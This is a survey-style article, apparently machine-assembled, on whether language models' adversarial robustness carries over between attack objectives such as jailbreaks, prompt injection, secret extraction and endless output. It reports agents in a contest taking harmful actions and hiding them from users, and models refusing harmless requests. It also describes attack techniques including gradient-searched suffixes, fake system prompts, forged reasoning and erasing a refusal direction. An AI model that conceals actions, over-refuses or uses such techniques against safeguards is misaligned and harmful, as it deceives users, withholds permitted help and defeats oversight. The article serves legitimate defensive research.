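# Does Adversarial Robustness Generalize Across Attack Objectives?

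## What is an attack objective, and what would it mean for robustness to carry over?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to behave correctly on inputs designed to make it fail. Researchers studied it closely in image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Large language models are vulnerable in more ways, because an attacker may want many different things from them. Developers usually train a model to resist one or a few of these aims, and it is unclear whether that training also protects against the rest.

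A travel company's assistant might answer customers' questions, read web pages and email for them, make and cancel bookings, and follow confidential instructions from the company. A customer presents a request for poison-making instructions as a scene in a novel, and the assistant supplies them; the likely victims are people who have never used the service. The owner of a web page plants text that leads the assistant to tell a traveller, wrongly, that no visa is necessary, and the traveller loses the trip. A competitor gets the assistant to reveal its confidential instructions, which include a password. This harms the company, and also its customers if the password gives access to their records. A hotel hides a line in an email that gets the assistant to cancel the customer's other reservation, and the customer loses money. Someone sends a message that makes the assistant write without stopping,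 so the company pays for the computation and other customers wait.

An attack objective is what the attacker wants the model to do. These five objectives differ in who is harmed and in what a correct response would have been. Published classifications divide attacks in similar ways. NIST, the US standards agency (2025), and *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (Wang, Walter and colleagues, 2025) both use availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* (Debar, Laskov and colleagues, 2024) adds aims such as stealing the model itself.

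The common names for attacks are based on different distinctions. Safety tuning trains a model to decline harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply with one anyway, as with the poison in the novel. An extraction attack makes a model reveal secrets from its context (the text it has been given) or from memorized training data. Prompt injection is text that overrides the developer's or user's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in third-party content, like the hotel's email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a screening system to approve it. This can work because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no internal mechanism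 that enforces a boundary between the two.

"Jailbreak" and "extraction attack" name what the attacker gets, whereas "prompt injection" names a way of taking control and leaves the goal open. An attacker could use a hidden instruction to get a false answer, leak a password or cancel a booking. NIST's taxonomy lists some attack classes several times because they can serve more than one goal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a rough association between the terms and attackers' goals. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, usually to get publicly harmful content, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user, usually to steal data or trigger actions. Because this association is only rough, a claim that a model resists prompt injection means little unless one knows which injected goals the testers tried.

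### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training means training on inputs chosen to make the current model fail, so that it learns to behave correctly on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it for image classifiers as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

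Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The pair $(x,y)$ is an image and its correct label, drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such pairs. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the image from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes, such as all changes that shift no pixel by more than a small amount. The loss $L$ grows as the network's answer gets further from the correct label.

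The attacker searches $\mathcal{S}$ for the change that makes the loss largest, and training adjusts $\theta$ to make that worst-case loss as small as possible. In practice, training alternates between attacking the current network and updating it on the attacked inputs. If the worst-case loss falls close to zero, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ fools the network. This guarantee covers only the attacks in $\mathcal{S}$ and the kind of failure that $L$ measures, and it depends on the loss becoming small. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says that this procedure, called *adversarial training*, seems to give good robustness at least against the type of perturbation used in training.

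For an image classifier the interesting choice was $\mathcal{S}$, because failure nearly always meant a wrong label. With language models the loss becomes a choice as well. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, state the problem in a form that makes this visible. In slightly simplified notation, with $r$ for the model's reply, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[W_{\theta}(x)\big],\qquad W_{\theta}(x)=\max_{x'\in\mathcal{A}(x)}\;\sum_{r} p_{\theta}(r\mid x')\,h(x,r).$$

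Now $x$ is a harmful request and $\mathcal{D}$ is a distribution of such requests. $W_{\theta}(x)$ is the best result the attacker can get with that request. $\mathcal{A}(x)$ contains every disguised version $x'$ that the attacker can build from $x$, and $p_{\theta}(r\mid x')$ is the probability that the model gives reply $r$ to the disguised request. The function $h(x,r)$ indicates whether the reply complies with the harmful request. If $h$ is 1 for compliance and 0 otherwise, the sum over replies is the probability that the attack succeeds.

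The function $h$ expresses the attacker's goal mathematically. If $h$ equals 1 when the reply contains the travel company's password, the formula describes training against leaks. If $h$ measures the length of the reply, the formula describes training against endless output. The distribution $\mathcal{D}$ has to change too, because training against leaks requires conversations that contain a secret, while training against false answers requires ordinary questions. The behaviour that training rewards also has to change. The model should decline the poison request, but when it reads the hotel's email, it should ignore the hidden line and continue the customer's task.

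In training runs, the attack's goal is written as plain text. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) builds each training item from a harmful request, a harmful reply for the attack to aim at, and a safe reply, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The attack looks for a perturbation that makes the harmful reply more likely. Training then raises the probability of the refusal and lowers that of the harmful reply. One version of the method adds a loss term on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes the same three-part items, and no text in such data mentions a password or a booking.

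The attack search and the training step can use different losses. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that standard adversarial training usually uses the same loss for both. Its own method searches for the point in a reply from which the model most strongly favours continuing harmfully, then trains the model to return to a refusal from there. To find out which objective a defence covers, one has to check both what the search maximizes and what the model learns to write instead.

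Attackers can also switch between goals. In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) largely used one search algorithm and changed the loss and the target text. Their attacks made LLaMA2-7b-chat, a safety-tuned chat model, reveal its hidden instructions, give users a web address chosen by the attacker, state false facts and generate text without stopping.

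### Objective, method and channel

Apart from the attacker's objective, a test can also differ from training in its attack method and delivery channel. The attack method is how the attacking input is found or written, whether by gradient search, another language model or a person. The delivery channel is where the text enters, such as the user's message, a web page or a tool's output. Researchers increasingly distinguish objective, method and channel. *SoK* (2026), a survey built around a catalogue of injection techniques called PIAtlas, leaves the attacker's objective, the delivery channel and the search method out of the catalogue.

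In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that varied only the attack objective. They gave OpenAI's reasoning models math problems containing a marked passage that the attacker controlled and the models were instructed to ignore. They kept the problems and attack method fixed and tried three goals, which were to make the model answer 42, give the correct answer plus one, or give the correct answer times seven. The design isolates the objective well, but the goals are similar, since each produces a wrong number. The experiment also involved no adversarial training on these tasks, so it shows how to vary an objective but does not measure whether trained robustness carries over.

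Xhonneux and colleagues changed the attack method between training and testing but kept the objective the same. In both, the attacker wanted help with a harmful request. During training, they attacked the model by slightly changing the numerical vectors that represent words inside it, which no user could do by typing. They then tested it with three attacks that produce real text. GCG uses gradients to search for a string to append to the request, AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has another language model repeatedly rewrite the request. Robustness carried over substantially to all three, which is useful because attacks on the vectors take far less computation.

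The clearest case for the channel is *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a computer terminal. It includes 56 attack scenarios and a tool that plants the malicious text in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output or archives. Each scenario has its own goal, such as stealing a login key, and a list of suitable places for the text. A tester can therefore move the text from a file to the terminal's output while keeping the goal and wording fixed. If a model ignores the text in the file but obeys it in the output, the difference comes from the channel.

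Many comparisons mix the three. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) tests prompt injection, prompt extraction and harmful requests separately, which is a sensible way to cover several threats. But its injections sit inside a marked block of data, its harmful requests go to the model directly as prompts, and its extraction attempts come from yet another dataset. If a model does well on one test and badly on another, the attacker's aim is only one possible reason.

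A workable rule is that the objective has changed when the success test $h$ has to change. Suppose developers train a model to refuse poison recipes and then test it on requests for fraudulent emails. The topic is new, but the objective is the same, because an attack still succeeds if the reply helps with something harmful. New objectives can be close to the old one, as the wrong sums are, or distant from it, and results for close objectives are weak evidence about distant ones.

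### Measuring what carries over

Cross-objective transfer is the change in robustness to one attack objective caused by training against a different one. Let $s_0(B)$ be the attack success rate for objective $B$ on a control model, and $s_A(B)$ the rate on a model that has had adversarial training against objective $A$ only. Then

$$T(A\to B)=\frac{s_0(B)-s_A(B)}{s_0(B)}.$$

This is the relative fall in attack success. A value of 1 means that attacks on $B$ no longer succeed, and 0 means that training against $A$ made no difference. A value below 0 is negative transfer, meaning the defence made $B$ easier to reach. $T(A\to B)$ need not equal $T(B\to A)$, so each direction has to be measured separately.

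The figures in the table below are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose the travel company trains its assistant only against harmful-instruction attacks, and testers make 1,000 attempts for each objective on both the control and the trained model.

| Objective (invented data) | Control model | Trained model | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions (used in training) | 60% | 6% | 0.90 |
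| Leaked secret | 50% | 30% | 0.40 |
| False answer | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Unauthorized tool call | 20% | 25% | −0.25 |

The first row shows that the training worked against the objective it targeted, but that row does not measure transfer. The leak row gives a transfer value of $(50-30)/50 = 0.40$, a partial benefit. The false-answer row shows no benefit. For tool calls the value is $(20-25)/20 = -0.25$, so 25% more attacks succeeded than before the training. A company that looked only at the first row would miss this increase.

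Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, use nearly the same quantity with the sign reversed, so a positive number means a higher risk. They warn that relative changes are inflated when the starting value is small. If endless-output attacks succeeded once in a hundred attempts on the control and twice in a hundred on the trained model, $T$ would be −1, even though only one more attack succeeded. They therefore report absolute scores as well as relative ones, and exclude from their totals comparisons that have both a very low baseline and a small absolute change.

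A success rate needs a stated unit, because it can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of target behaviours for which at least one attempt succeeds. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attacker gets ten attempts at every behaviour, the rate is 10% by attempts and about 65% by behaviours. The rate can also depend on the grader. Across the runs of Nguyen and colleagues, the mean success rate was 19.6% when a language model judged the outcome and 15.4% when fixed checks did. A transfer measurement therefore has to use the same unit and the same grader for both models.

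### What a clean test needs

The control in the formula should be the same starting model, given the same amount of further training without the defence. Any further training can shift a model's behaviour, and comparing the defended model with the untouched original would count that shift as an effect of the defence. Meng and colleagues checked this in four cases by training the original model on school mathematics problems, with a matching learning rate, batch size and number of steps. In one case, a fairness defence raised the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse by 56.3%, and the mathematics training alone raised it by 19.9%. In another, a privacy defence raised it by 35.2% while the mathematics training lowered it by 5.8%, so comparing with the untouched original had understated the damage.

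Objective $B$ must also be absent from the adversarial training. This is hard to ensure, because a collection of harmful requests may include requests to write disinformation or find a stranger's address, and training on those partly covers falsehoods and privacy. Overlap between test sets causes a similar problem. Meng and colleagues searched their nine benchmarks for near-identical prompts before trusting the comparison, and a manual review confirmed no matches. Earlier safety tuning may also have covered $B$. A matched control shares that history, so the difference between the two models still isolates the effect of the new training, but the result then describes a model that already had some protection.

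Testers need adaptive attacks, meaning attacks developed against the model under test, for both the trained model and the control. Retraining can make a static set of attacks, collected earlier against another model, fail without making new attacks any harder to find, and this would look like positive transfer. MetaSecAlign, a model trained against prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a static benchmark, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with an adaptive search. They tested 12 defences, most of which had originally reported rates near zero, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

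Even adaptive attacks give only a lower bound on what a stronger attacker could do. On a subset of their scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded every time. Transfer compares two such lower bounds, so it can err in either direction if testers try harder on one model than on the other. Using the same attack budget for both models helps. Reporting results at several budgets also helps, because an attack strong enough to break both models every time gives a transfer of zero and hides any difference in how much effort each one took.

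The last requirement is a check for over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble forbidden ones. A model that declines everything leaks nothing, states no falsehoods and cancels no bookings, so its measured transfer would be perfect for every objective even though the model would be useless. Xhonneux and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in an earlier defence called R2D2. Its evaluation had used the normal chat format for the safety tests but not for the usefulness tests, which hid the problem. When they gave the model 40 harmless requests in chat format, phrased with the same grammar as the harmful ones ("Tell me a story"), it often refused. Akhondzadeh and colleagues still reported some over-refusal in October 2026. For an agent, the check should include whether it finishes the user's task, since an assistant that abandons every email containing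 a suspicious line has not handled the attack well.

Most published studies lack at least one of these conditions. Meng and colleagues observe that researchers almost always evaluate a defence only against the risk it targets, so transfer cannot be measured. Nasr and colleagues found that most defences are no longer tested against strong adaptive attacks. The study by Meng and colleagues is a partial exception. It measures risks that the defences did not target, including over-refusal, but it has matched controls for only four cases and uses fixed prompts and templates.

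## How well do safety-tuned models resist attacks with other aims?

A model that reliably declines harmful requests can still be easy to attack for other purposes. Published tests of finished models have shown this repeatedly, but they rarely show why, because a finished model has gone through many training steps, often runs behind separate filters, and almost never comes with a matched control. If such a model leaks passwords easily, safety tuning may have had no effect on leaks, or it may have reduced them slightly.

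### One search algorithm, many targets

In 2024, Geiping and colleagues attacked an unusually cautious model. They chose LLaMA2-7b-chat partly because Meta had tuned it extensively for safety, and they ran it with Meta's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Meta later withdrew this prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

For most attacks, they used GCG, a gradient-based search, and changed what the attack string had to achieve. To make the model state a falsehood, they searched for a string that would get it to name a television character as president of the United States. The model normally corrected such claims, but under attack it stated the falsehood and elaborated on it. The attack had a success score of 83%.

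A single string optimized on a collection of system prompts to extract hidden instructions scored 90% on prompts that the search had never used, even though the model was explicitly told not to reveal them. The score was 55% when the string also had to make the model send the prompt to the attacker through an imaginary email tool.

In the refund attack, the model played a car dealer's chatbot, with instructions that all sales were final and that it must never grant a refund. A string of 64 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) made it offer one 100% of the time. The researchers also tried to waste computation by searching for a string that would make the model start repeating a greeting. Once the model had left the normal chat format, it kept producing gibberish, and the average reply grew from 128 tokens to 6,019. Other strings ended any conversation immediately or maximized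 refusals, which matters for defences that work by refusing.

Geiping and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each attack string and averaged how much of the target text appeared in them, so a score of 83% does not mean that 83% of attempts succeeded. They also searched longer on harder problems, from 500 to 3,000 steps, so the scores do not rank the objectives by difficulty. The attacks required white-box access to the model's weights, and the main results come from this one small model. Separate searches against larger versions reached 62% for leaks on the 13-billion-parameter model and 41% for refunds on the 70-billion-parameter model.

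Even so, after extensive safety tuning, an attacker who had the weights could still achieve at least four other goals. The successful strings had features in common. Many imitated program code, and others left brackets open, which the model then closed in its reply as if it were still completing the user's message. If the same trick works for several goals, a defence against it might help with all of them, but Geiping and colleagues did not test such a defence.

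### The 2025 agent competition

Attackers without access to the weights can also achieve many goals. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute held a public contest to attack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The attacks were adaptive, since participants could revise them after seeing the agents' responses.

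In each scenario, an agent had tools and a set of rules, and participants tried to make it commit a specific violation. In one, they had to get a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. In another, they had to get a pharmaceutical sales agent to sell insulin for $350 a vial when regulations capped the price at $35. The organizers called this second type a conflicting objective, because the agent adopts a harmful goal that overrides its rules. The remaining types were prohibited content, such as malicious code or scams, and prohibited actions with tools. Attacks were either direct, in the user's messages, or indirect, in third-party data.

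| Type of violation | Direct | Indirect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| Confidentiality breach | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Conflicting objective | 7.0% | – | 7.0% |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

These rates are shares of user sessions. That is a different unit from the 1.8 million attempts, of which about 3.4% succeeded.

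Prohibited actions were the hardest violation to cause through the user's messages (direct attacks) but the easiest to cause through third-party data (indirect attacks), where the success rate was almost nine times as high. The direct results alone suggest that the agents were better at preventing misuse of their tools than at protecting secrets, but the indirect results suggest the opposite.

The combined column mixes the effects of objective and channel, because its rates depend on how participants divided their sessions between direct and indirect attacks. If each rate is a weighted average, indirect attacks made up about 42% of the sessions aimed at confidentiality and 36% of those aimed at actions. If the share had been 42% for both, actions would have had the higher combined rate, at about 18%. A red team that used the combined rates to plan its work could therefore easily pick the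 wrong priority. Comparisons within one column do not isolate the objective either, because scenarios also differed in their agents, tools and rules.

Most successful attacks were tailored to one model and one goal, but some worked almost unchanged for many goals. The organizers found these by comparing embeddings of successful single-message attacks and linking those that were nearly identical but had different targets. One template, with little changed except the harmful task inserted into it, caused violations in 58% of all behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. Fake system prompts were among the most common strategies, and variants of them succeeded on every model and every behaviour.

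This suggests that attacks with different aims often exploit a shared weakness. A model that accepts a forged instruction as genuine is vulnerable whatever the attacker's aim. But the aim still mattered, since the template failed for 42% of behaviours even on the most susceptible model.

The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks for a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART) and ran it on 19 models. A single query caused violations in 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With about ten queries per behaviour, the rate was close to 100% for most models. At that point models look equally weak against every objective, so any difference between objectives shows up only when attackers have few tries.

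### Uneven results for newer models

Gray Swan has since held recurring contests on indirect prompt injection alone. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection, rounds ran from late 2025 through August 2026, and attackers' goals included stealing private data, destroying data and triggering unintended payments. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed one contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

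All the attacks were indirect, which removes one source of confusion, but the agents worked in three different settings. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that called text-based tools, 3.1% on agents that operated a graphical interface, and 2.5% on coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were instead weakest with the graphical interface. Attackers' goals also differed between settings, so the averages again combine the effect of the objective with the effect of where the attack text arrives.

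Unusually, the contest measured two outcomes on the same attempts. In most scenarios the agent had to take a harmful action and then hide it in its reply to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the criteria for concealment in about 53% of those cases. The more robust models took the action in only 1% to 3% of attempts, but when they did, their replies met the criteria 24% to 46% of the time. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more robust overall than Nova 1 Premier, yet it concealed the action more often after taking it, at 38% against 33%. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that resisting the action and resisting the cover-up are at least partly independent.

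They also found another template, which presented the task as a simulation with its own control panel. With minimal changes, it worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Anthropic's own reports show that scores for different aims do not always improve together. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports better resistance to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6 had. In tests of cyber-related coding, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably but also declined more harmless ones. Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, although Anthropic describes its overall resistance to attacks on agents as broadly comparable to that of two earlier models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, while its refusals of malicious coding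 and computer-use requests stayed at a similar level. If robustness were one general quality, these measures should rise and fall together more than they do, but successive models differ in too many ways to tell what caused the changes.

Progress can also be uneven within a single objective. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI tested whether combinations of publicly known jailbreak techniques could get four models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these five domains. Among 1,000 random combinations, it found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

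With combinations chosen by experts, the number of universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to zero on Grok 4.5, while the numbers for the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. These domains differ in topic but share an objective. If protection does not extend from biology to chemistry, there is little reason to expect it to extend to a different objective, such as leaking data. However, the developer may have added a filter for biology alone, in which case the result would not be evidence about how training generalizes.

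Filters complicate many of these comparisons. The security vendor Reco attacked Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with several aims and gave them nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 1% of the time. Fable 5's rate varied with the aim of the attack, from 37% for attempts to disrupt operations to 68% for the most frequently blocked category. If a separate filter produced the empty responses, Fable 5's score reflects that filter as much as the model's training.

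Other features of a test can matter as much as the attacker's aim. In the injection contest, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). On a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, the success rate was 4.7% with one try and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reports that its successor, Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 injection attempts in a constrained coding environment, but in a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200.

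The attack method can have an even larger effect. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) raised the success rate of harmful requests against the open model Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct from 0.6% to 96.5% by writing the beginning of the model's reply. A gap between the published rates for two objectives therefore means little unless the testers used comparable methods, channels and numbers of tries.

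### Do models rank the same way for every objective?

Comparing model rankings avoids part of this problem, because it tests only whether the models that do well against one aim also do well against another. The most useful benchmark for this purpose is b3, which the security company Lakera built with researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) classifies each of the benchmark's attacks separately by objective and by delivery channel. In its ten simulated applications, attackers try, for instance, to extract a cycling coach's confidential instructions, plant a phishing link in a travel plan, or make a chatbot talk only about Winnie the Pooh, which counts as denial of service.

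Players of an online game wrote 194,331 different attacks against seven models. The researchers chose 210 of the strongest and replayed them against 34 models, scoring from 0 to 1 how fully each attack reached its goal. The best and worst models changed with the type of task, such as revealing hidden text or misusing a tool, but stayed fairly consistent when the researchers changed the application's defences, for example with a stricter system prompt.

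So a model's rank seems to depend on what the attacker wants. But the evidence is limited because several task types were tested on only one application. The Winnie the Pooh test is the only one for denial of service, and a model could do badly on it because of a quirk in that chatbot's memory log. The set of attacks was also fixed, and most of them were not developed against the model being tested.

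Bazinska and colleagues also measured how well the rankings agreed. They designed ten more applications with similar channels but different objectives from the same broad categories, and had a language model rewrite the attacks to fit. The new ranking correlated with the original at 0.75, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. They then had the attacks rewritten back for the original applications, which restored the original objectives, but the correlation was only 0.57. The rewriting had made the attacks less effective, and weaker attacks alone evidently changed the ranking at least as much as new objectives did.

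Both figures are rough. Bazinska and colleagues note that about 97% of random rankings would correlate less than 0.75 with the original and about 90% less than 0.57. Those percentages fit a ranking of the seven models in the game. With all 34 models, a random ranking would almost never reach 0.57. The new objectives were also close to the old ones, so the 0.75 is weak evidence about whether a model that keeps secrets will also resist stating falsehoods.

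Comparisons between separate studies are mixed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was the safest of the 32 open models that Li and colleagues attacked with harmful requests, but on b3 it scored 0.45, where lower is better, and many other models did better. Most of those models were closed and not among the 32, which explains much of the apparent drop in rank. GLM-4.5-Air, an open model tested in both studies, did worse than GPT-OSS-20B in each.

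Results differ more clearly for Grok. Grok 4 scored 0.20 on b3, better than GPT-5 at 0.28 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.36. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful injections against all their models, only the Claude family was more robust than Grok 4 and the GPT models. But in the tests by Timm and colleagues, Grok 4.5 had the largest number of universal jailbreaks, while the GPT model had none. These are different versions of Grok, so the contrast is suggestive at best. Claude models did well in all three sets of tests.

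Small differences in rank may also be due to chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares models that share a training recipe and finds that some prompts work on one model and fail on another. Nearly all of these were borderline prompts that fell on different sides of a threshold for the two models. A real reversal occurred in only one of 240,825 combinations of model pair and prompt.

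The largest set of correlations comes from Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They looked for a few underlying traits that could account for the differences between 134 models' scores on eight safety benchmarks. One general trait explained 47% of the variation, and three explained 77%. They called the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

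Scores on two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89, so a model that refuses one set usually refuses the other. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.01, but it correlated at 0.65 with contextual harm. Strict models also tended to decline more harmless requests. Scores on both benchmarks correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on a test of answering harmless requests.

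The 0.01 correlation does not prove that robustness fails to carry over from harmful requests to falsehoods. Most of the benchmark items are plain requests, and a model that answers ordinary questions truthfully may still state a falsehood under attack. The traits are also not cleanly separated. The one named truthfulness also draws on Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of harmful requests, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could not firmly decide between two traits and three. A better test would compare adaptive attacks for two very different objectives across the same large group of models, which none of these correlations does.

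Even a correlation across models would not measure cross-objective transfer. Suppose refusal training made models somewhat more truthful, but the developers who did the most of it spent the least effort on factual accuracy. The two effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero. A high correlation could be just as misleading, because careful developers may train separately against every objective they can think of. Distinguishing these cases requires a comparison with a matched control.

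## Why might robustness carry over, and why might it not?

Research on how attacks work inside models gives reasons to expect robustness to carry over to new objectives and reasons to doubt it. If attacks with different goals exploit the same weakness, a defence that repairs it should help against all of them. But safety tuning may mainly teach a model when to refuse, in which case it should help only where a refusal would stop the attack.

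### The case for a shared weakness

An attacker can use a hidden line in an email for many goals because the travel assistant each time makes the same mistake of following text it should only read. A model that reliably separated instructions from data would ignore the line, whatever the attacker's goal.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) treats the lack of separation between instructions and data as the root cause of prompt injection, and also links it to attacks that extract hidden system prompts. Developers usually mark instructions and data with labels or special tokens. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

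*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides the best evidence that attackers can use one weakness for several goals. Tags in the text a model receives mark the system prompt, the user's messages, tool output and the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues wrote fake reasoning in the target model's style and placed it where only outside text belongs.

Forged reasoning worked in two experiments with different objectives and channels. In the first, the researchers added it to 313 harmful requests. Six OpenAI models had complied with at most 4% of the plain requests and standard jailbreaks. With the forgery, the success rate exceeded 80% on three of them and ranged from 17% to 52% on the GPT-5 models. In the second, the researchers put the forgery in a web page that an agent had to summarize, to make the agent upload a file of secrets. An ordinary injection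 succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on all but one model, where it reached 26%. With forged reasoning, the rate was 56% to 70%.

Forged reasoning succeeded about as often with absurd justifications as with plausible ones (60% against 63%), but when Ye and colleagues kept the argument and removed the model's characteristic style, success fell from 61% to 10%. They also trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which tag surrounded a piece of text. In a test conversation, the classifier gave the model's real reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, even when the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags. Across 1,000 attempts to steal data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers detected the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time where they detected the most.

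Whether a defence would carry over depends on how it stops the attack. Ye and colleagues distinguish models that use the source of a text to decide whether to follow it from models that have memorized what attacks look like. A model that uses the source ignores commands in a web page however they are phrased, and this resistance should extend to new goals because a command's source does not depend on its goal. A model that has only memorized to refuse requests for secret files might still cancel the traveller's booking. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mostly on memorization, which would explain why adaptive attacks defeat models with nearly perfect benchmark scores. Training on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source, is an attempt to teach models to use the source instead.

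Zverev and colleagues changed the architecture instead. Their method applies a fixed rotation to the vectors that represent data, so the same word is represented differently in a document than in an instruction. They then trained models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, without any attacks. Average injection success was 4.9% on one benchmark and 36% on a harder one, compared with 14.7% and 45% for models that had only text markers. The shared-weakness hypothesis predicts this improvement, since the training data contained no attacker's goal to memorize, but the improvement was far from complete, especially on the harder benchmark.

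Even a defence that perfectly separated real instructions from forged or misplaced ones would not stop some attacks. When a customer asks for poison-making instructions as a scene in a novel, the assistant is right to treat the message as a user's instruction but wrong to carry it out. Such a defence therefore may not help with harmful requests, and training a model to refuse harmful requests may not teach it to check where instructions come from.

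### The case that safety tuning teaches refusal

Much adversarial training rewards one behaviour, such as the one-line refusal that Xhonneux and colleagues used throughout. Such training could make refusal much harder to switch off without changing how the model checks a fact or decides that a reply is finished. The model should answer a traveller who asks whether they need a visa, so an attacker who wants that answer to be false doesn't have to overcome a refusal. An attacker who wants an endless reply may not have to either, because the reply can begin as a helpful one.

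Research on the insides of models makes this worry more specific. As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these activations over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is an arrow in that space, the refusal direction. If $\hat r$ is the arrow scaled to length 1 and $x$ is an activation, then

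$$x' = x-\hat r\,(\hat r\cdot x)$$

removes the part of $x$ that lies along the arrow and leaves the rest unchanged.

Arditi and colleagues tested this on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. They also examined one adversarial suffix on a small Qwen model and found that it strongly suppressed the same direction. An attack can therefore work by turning off refusal, which a defence can counter by keeping refusal on.

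Most other abilities barely depended on the direction. Removing it from Llama-3 70B lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 79.9 to 79.8, and its score on school mathematics problems from 91.2 to 90.8. These results show that refusal can be separated from ordinary competence, which makes refusal-specific robustness plausible. But the tests contain no attacks, so they do not measure resistance to leaks or endless output.

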